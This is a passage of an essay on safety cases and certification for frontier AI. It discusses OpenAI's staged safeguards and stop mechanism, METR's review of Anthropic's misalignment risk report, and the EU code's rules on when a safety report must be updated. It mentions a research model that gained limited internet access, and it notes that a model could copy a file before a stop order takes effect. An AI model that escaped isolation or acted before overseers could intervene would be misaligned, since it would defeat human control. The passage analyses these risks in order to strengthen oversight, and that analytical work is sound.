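When the duties begin, they will generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Lawmakers often make such exceptions so that companies don't have to redo old work. But the exception gives a provider a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even when a better one is available. Boeing had a comparable reason to keep amending the 737's certificate.

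### Safety cases for frontier AI

The developers of the most capable AI systems have borrowed another method, the *safety case*, from older industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can contain a proof, but it can also rely on tests, monitoring records and expert judgement.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that developers could make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour nobody has seen before.

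The company had a practical reason to look at training as well as release. It had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed them on 1 October. A certificate that starts at release would have come too late for that model.

On 18 November the company published a fuller account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages:

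| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments for training, with no live internet access |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | Tests of the model's alignment and close monitoring of its behaviour |
| Release to customers | Protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale |

OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its release. Each move changes the model's use (d) even if the model itself (v) stays the same, so the earlier safety argument may no longer apply. A model that was safe in an isolated test environment has new opportunities to cause harm once it can edit the company's code.

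The account contains one impressive number. OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, and the job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. But the 35 seconds begin with the order. As with the water tank, the delay that matters is:

> total delay = time to detect the problem + time to decide + time to stop

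If nobody notices a problem for a day, a faster stop makes almost no difference. A model might also do something irreversible within 35 seconds, such as sending a copy of a file. The 35-second figure describes one safeguard and doesn't set an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

#### Who reviews OpenAI's models

OpenAI's own leaders have made the main decisions. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Models that reach "High" capability need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and those that reach "Critical" also need them during development.

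OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organisations that will evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

Outside assessment is better than a company assessing its own models, especially if the assessors can talk to employees and see evidence that the public can't. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and they have no legal power to stop a model the way the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. The MAX also shows that access and authority are not enough if outside assessors lack the time or expertise to understand a system that keeps changing.

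#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has also reviewed a safety argument by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning aims that their developers did not intend.

METR's best guess in its October 2026 review was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

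An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited can be sound. The warehouse robot, too, is safe partly because of what it can't do. But the argument weakens with each more capable model, so it holds only for a limited time, even if nobody states the limit. At the current pace of AI development, that may be only months. If a new model can do what the old one couldn't, Anthropic will need better evidence about the model's aims or the company's safeguards, the two areas where METR was least convinced.

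METR was not confident, either, that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This greatly limits what a reassuring report can show. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that the developer's checks would miss a dangerous model half the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance only to:

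> (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3 per cent

With checks that miss one dangerous model in a hundred, it would fall to about 0.1 per cent. The two reports might look identical to a reader who didn't know how good the checks were.

#### When a developer must update its report

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more definite rules about timing. It applies to companies that sign it and make models with what the AI Act calls "systemic risk". They send a safety report on each such model to the European Commission's AI Office around the time they release it. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include:

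- further training, new tools or more computing power that materially change what the model can do;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss;
- new findings that cast doubt on the earlier tests.

If the company deliberately changes the model, it must complete the new assessment before it offers the changed version. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model and the ways people can use it have not changed, or when the company will release a more capable model within a month.

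These triggers cover new uses and new evidence as well as new versions, so they match the three kinds of change that can invalidate a certificate better than the Changed Product Rule did. The six-month rule is the closest the code comes to a horizon. It is much weaker than the horizon Dalrymple and colleagues propose, because a model does not automatically shut down when its report is out of date. The company has to act, or the Commission has to make it act, using powers under the AI Act that took effect in August 2026.

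OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to follow the code and California's law on frontier AI. It mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. In some cases, it also covers the risk that models used only inside the company will evade oversight. That leaves much of what happens before release to OpenAI's voluntary rules.

#### From "low risk" to a number

A quantitative certificate must specify every term in Pr_M(v, operating in d, violates S within time T) ≤ ε. Developers can name the version v and take a rough value for T from the EU code. They have much more difficulty specifying the use d, because millions of people can apply the model to almost anything. S is usually a phrase such as "catastrophic harm", with no mathematical definition, and nobody has a world model M that covers all the ways a general-purpose AI might cause such harm.

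The remaining term is ε, and Anthropic's description of risk as "low" shows why a number matters. If each of 100 reports carries an independent risk of one in 1,000, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent. At one in 100,000 per report, it is about 0.1 per cent. A government might accept the second total and reject the first, but "low" could describe the risk in either case.

Asking developers to add a numerical risk estimate would not solve the problem by itself. Boeing's engineers worked to numerical targets, but their calculations depended on a false assumption about pilots. A developer that wrote "one in 100,000" without a tested risk model would make the uncertainty harder to see. For now, METR's explanation of why it agreed with Anthropic, and of which parts of the argument it did not trust, is more useful than a figure nobody could check.
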